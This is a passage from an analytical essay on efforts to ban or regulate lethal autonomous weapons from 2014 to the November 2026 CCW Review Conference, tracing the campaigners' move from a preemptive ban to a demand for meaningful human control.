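Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban on the first day of the meeting, and Cuba did so on the last. Pakistan had already called for one in 2013, so the laureates cannot have prompted its support. Ecuador and Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol, and Ecuador called the protocol on blinding lasers an "excellent example". The Czech Republic disagreed, saying "This is nothing like blinding lasers." None of the five states calling for a ban was among the six countries that the Nobel Women's Initiative had named as users of increasingly autonomous weapons.

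Austria asked states to freeze their existing programmes and not start new ones, which was less than a ban. On the first day, Spain had opposed a moratorium because nobody had defined what it would cover, and France because it might hamper civilian research. The US delegation thought it was too early to decide where the talks should lead.

Far more governments supported meaningful human control. Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a paper for the delegates, argued that existing law already assumes that people control when, where and how they use weapons. Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, among others, stressed the need for such control. By Wareham's account, only India and the United States seemed hesitant. The American delegate said the phrase did not capture everything that people do in developing and using a weapon,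 and preferred the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The phrase was popular partly because using it committed nobody to very much. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical sessions, reported a widespread understanding that people should always keep some sort of control, but no clear idea of what that control should look like. A government could treat the phrase as the basis for a ban or as a substitute for one. Pakistan said this "vague" notion would not satisfy it as an alternative to prohibition.

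Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his report on the Friday afternoon. Delegates made only small corrections, since the report was his own. In the four-page final version, CCW/MSP/2014/3, he listed a preemptive ban as one of four options, alongside exchanging information, developing best practices and a moratorium on research. He included the ban without recommending it, because his job was to reflect the discussion and five states had asked for one. He also reported that most delegations thought it too early to say where the talks would lead. On human control, he wrote that many found the concept potentially useful while others wanted to study it further. This is weaker than the "emerging consensus" that Wareham saw in the report.

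The Campaign's facts mostly match other accounts. The Arms Control Association, a Washington-based group outside the Campaign's delegation, also counted five states for a ban. Boulanin and Grip mention neither those five nor the laureates' statement, and give more space to Austria's moratorium. They also write that Israel took no position in May. Wareham's account is probably right, because she had several note-takers in the room and her detailed record of Israel's remarks closely matches what Israel said in November.

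Her claim that the call for a ban was "central to the deliberations" is more doubtful. The call was central in that Arkin, Waxman and several governments argued against it. But most states wanted more discussion before choosing any course. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) acknowledged this, even though the organization behind it was a member of the Campaign.

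### The November decision

Simon-Michel told UN Geneva (2014) that the May meeting had shown "a real interest in continuing to explore the issue". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted the next round to be a more formal Group of Governmental Experts, with weeks of talks instead of days. In an October speech, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported "continued deliberations" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

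The CCW's members considered the question at their annual meeting on 13 and 14 November. The Campaign cited the laureates again in its statement. At one of the Campaign's side events, the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International presented another moral appeal, an interfaith call for governments to work towards a ban.

Most of the 20 speakers on autonomous weapons favoured more informal talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons*. In the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the American delegation saw "value in continuing our discussions". Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic" but did not object, although doing so could have ended the talks.

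The new chair, Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, proposed five days of informal talks with official documents, and nobody objected. Governments adopted a slightly weaker text, later published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), which set a meeting of "up to five days" in the week of 13 April 2015 and did not provide for official documents. The text otherwise kept the terms of the 2013 mandate, so the Campaign, which had asked for a more formal process, got at most one extra day.

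## What became of the demand, 2014 to 2026

The Campaign first used the laureates' statement as a sign that its coalition was growing. Speaking to governments in November 2014, Wareham (2014) listed the laureates among that year's new supporters but did not repeat any of their arguments. Her list also included a Canadian robotics company that had pledged not to help develop fully autonomous weapons.

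When Firstpost interviewed Williams during the April 2016 talks in Geneva, the outlet mentioned the laureates in its introduction, but she did not bring them up. She cited a letter in which, by her count, 3,100 members of the artificial intelligence (AI) community had called for a ban. The researchers were better placed than the laureates to say what the technology would be able to do.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer, examines the Campaign's tactics at length. It discusses the open letters from technology experts and names the physicist Stephen Hawking as a well-known supporter, but does not mention the laureates' statement. It also says that celebrities were "not directly involved" with the Campaign, which overlooks Williams.

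Nobel laureates later backed a broader appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 peace prize, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross. The laureates of 2014 had set no deadline but had made a more specific demand, a ban on one kind of weapon.

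### The talks after 2014

The CCW held two more informal meetings of experts, in 2015 and 2016. The treaty's Review Conference, a larger meeting held every five years, followed in December 2016. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2016) published replies to 16 objections to a ban and urged governments to set up a formal expert group, which it said would "create the expectation of an outcome". Governments agreed, giving the campaigners the process they had wanted since 2014.

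The Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. Its progress was slow, according to Digital Watch's online guide to the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2018 the group listed four options, ranging from a binding treaty to no new measures. The CCW's members endorsed guiding principles in 2019, but in 2021 the group could not agree on recommendations.

In 2023 governments gave the group a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. By November 2024 the provisional draft included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase combined the "control" that most states had favoured in 2014 with the "judgment" that the United States had preferred.

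Supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the second set up consultations in New York. Neither imposed a ban, so governments could vote for them without committing to much.

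### From a ban to human control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots changed its demand during 2019. In March it was still asking governments for a "ban treaty or protocol" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019), although it also wanted the treaty to state a general principle of human control. In November it distributed its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had prepared with her Harvard law students. The word "preemptive" appears in that document only in a footnote, in the title of an older report.

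Docherty's proposal covered every weapon that selects and engages targets based on what its sensors detect. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that inherently lack such control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. They would regulate the remaining weapons through "positive obligations", which are things a state must do. A treaty might require operators to understand a weapon before activating it, or limit how long it could operate and over how large an area.

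Docherty also suggested banning weapons that select human beings as targets, even if the weapons are under meaningful human control. Such a weapon would have to represent people through data such as weight, heat or sound, and she argued that killing on that basis violates human dignity.

She gave several reasons for the new design. A broad scope would keep troublesome technology from escaping regulation, and because the duty applied to conduct, the drafters would not have to predict how machines would develop. Most states had also already endorsed some form of human control. The Campaign probably had a political reason too. Rosert and Sauer counted only 30 states behind its call for a ban in 2020, whereas most governments at least nominally supported human control.

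The proposal dealt with some of the problems in the laureates' statement. The treaty would cover Phalanx and Harpy without necessarily banning them. States could keep Phalanx if they met the conditions for its use. Harpy would be a harder case because it searches a wide area, and its legality would depend largely on the limits negotiators set. The duty would also apply to the police, as Amnesty International had wanted in 2014. Docherty recommended reporting and verification measures but said little else about how states would check one another's compliance.

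The Campaign still saw itself as pursuing a ban. It wrote that the combined rules would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where Docherty taught, said that negotiators would have to examine existing weapons, but that the restrictions were "narrow and directed at future ones". In a follow-up paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) told states to move from discussing the problem to "crafting a solution".

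Even so, the demand changed substantially. In 2018, Human Rights Watch still argued that states should adopt a preemptive ban to comply with the Martens Clause, the passage on public conscience that delegates had debated in 2014. By November 2021 the coalition had shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), its guide for policymakers, described the coalition's aim as "limits on autonomy in weapon systems", which a government can accept and still build autonomous weapons.

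### Whether the landmine model fits

Rosert and Sauer thought the Campaign was relying too much on methods that had worked against landmines and blinding lasers. They objected to its main argument, the kind of treaty it wanted and its plans for leaving the CCW, but found no fault with its lobbying, its expert briefings or its work with sympathetic governments. Their criticism was friendly, since Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the Campaign's founders.

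Earlier campaigners could simply say that mines maim civilians or that blinding is cruel. Autonomy is harder to stigmatize because engineers can add it to almost any weapon and it leaves no distinctive wound. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer thought it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature.

In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer had also criticized the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because it makes the weapons acceptable once machines can. They wanted campaigners to argue from human dignity instead, because better software would not answer that objection.

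This is good advice about weapons that target people. It is less useful for weapons that attack radar or other machines, because no one's dignity is at stake when a weapon selects a radar as its target. Campaigners would need other arguments for restricting those weapons, such as the danger of accidental escalation.

Rosert and Sauer also recommended a duty of human control rather than a ban, and welcomed the Campaign's 2019 paper as a step in that direction. They wanted supporters to stay in the CCW and challenge its habit of deciding by consensus, which they said the convention does not strictly require. They thought it was too early to leave, since no government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Theory also suggested that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones.

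Williams, however, told Firstpost in 2016 that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had succeeded because supporters negotiated outside the UN, and that consensus "really means dictatorship by one". The World Politics Review article *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* reports that supporters of each earlier treaty left the CCW after one failed attempt, while campaigners against killer robots had stayed for two cycles of Review Conferences. They stayed partly because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the meetings.

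The campaigners continued to defend the use of precedents, though more for drafting a treaty than for persuading states to accept one. Some states had suggested that such new technology would complicate the process. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic disagreed, and looked to earlier law for models of each part of the 2019 proposal. This does not answer Rosert and Sauer's point about persuasion, because a veto can still block a treaty that is easy to draft. Sauer remained hopeful, and in *Stepping back from the brink* he called regulation difficult "yet imperative and feasible".

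### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The decision on whether to negotiate fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

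In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but his account of the week largely agrees with the news reports.

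Support had grown a great deal since May 2014, when five states called for a ban. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Those states did not necessarily support a ban, because a binding instrument could allow many autonomous weapons under certain conditions. But 98 is about half the UN's membership, well over the third that Rosert and Sauer had thought necessary.

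Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *Killer robots* (Imogen Foulkes, NPR, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary that draws on reporting by Politico, says that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto.

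Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Diplomats or reporters had now identified five of the six countries that the Nobel Women's Initiative named in 2014, all except China, as opposing binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

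Løvold followed the changes to the text through the final night. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Supporters gave up the word "protocol" in stages and accepted "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still called on governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

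Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but by his own account it was Russia that held out against the word "negotiate" at the end. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week and plainly did not want binding rules, but it is less clear that it would have blocked the last draft alone.

Under the final decision, governments will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and an expert group will report in 2028. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description is more accurate,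 because governments have not committed to binding rules and any one of them can still block them in 2028.

The Campaign had adopted the design Rosert and Sauer preferred, and the argument from dignity was prominent in 2026. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that machines making life-and-death decisions was "not something that you can fix with better technology". Neither change overcame the Russian veto, so the consensus rule now looks like a bigger obstacle than the Campaign's message. Majority voting might remove that obstacle, but a country willing to hold up an agenda would probably object to a new voting rule.

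Some supporters of a ban now want to negotiate it in another forum. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, urged states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stronger, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could refuse to join, as several major powers did with the landmine treaty.

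### The forecast and the word "preemptive"

In the longer of their two forecasts, the laureates put the weapons 20 to 30 years away, between 2034 and 2044. Williams had dropped that forecast by 2016. She told Firstpost that the Campaign used to describe the weapons as a couple of decades away, until roboticists said "you are crazy". She now considered them "essentially real".

People who followed the 2026 conference disagreed about whether the weapons were in use yet. Tegmark said that "slaughterbots", his name for them, were already killing civilians. An Amnesty International official told Common Dreams, in *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The Associated Press cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in "some select instances", but not widely.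 Foulkes wrote that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but that humans remained in control "for now", though very remotely.

Foulkes reported a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but by her account people still controlled the drones, so these deaths are not evidence that the forecast has come true. The claims of strikes without human control come mainly from campaigners, who have a reason to present the danger as immediate, and outsiders would struggle to confirm them.

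Under the literal definition, the forecast was already out of date when the laureates published it, because Rosert and Sauer, like Topol, classed Harpy as fully autonomous. If the laureates meant weapons that can hunt people in open and changing surroundings, the reports from 2026 suggest that limited use has probably begun, eight years before the earliest date in the longer estimate. The experts who expected the weapons sooner seem to have been more accurate.

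A ban adopted now would therefore not be preemptive in the strict sense. But the blinding-laser precedent was a little less strict than campaigners tended to suggest. Rosert and Sauer counted that ban as preventive even though, as they noted, some variants of laser weapons had reached the battlefield before governments adopted it in 1995. By that looser standard, a ban on autonomous weapons could still be preventive if governments adopted it before the weapons became common, though the CCW will not receive its expert group's report until 2028.
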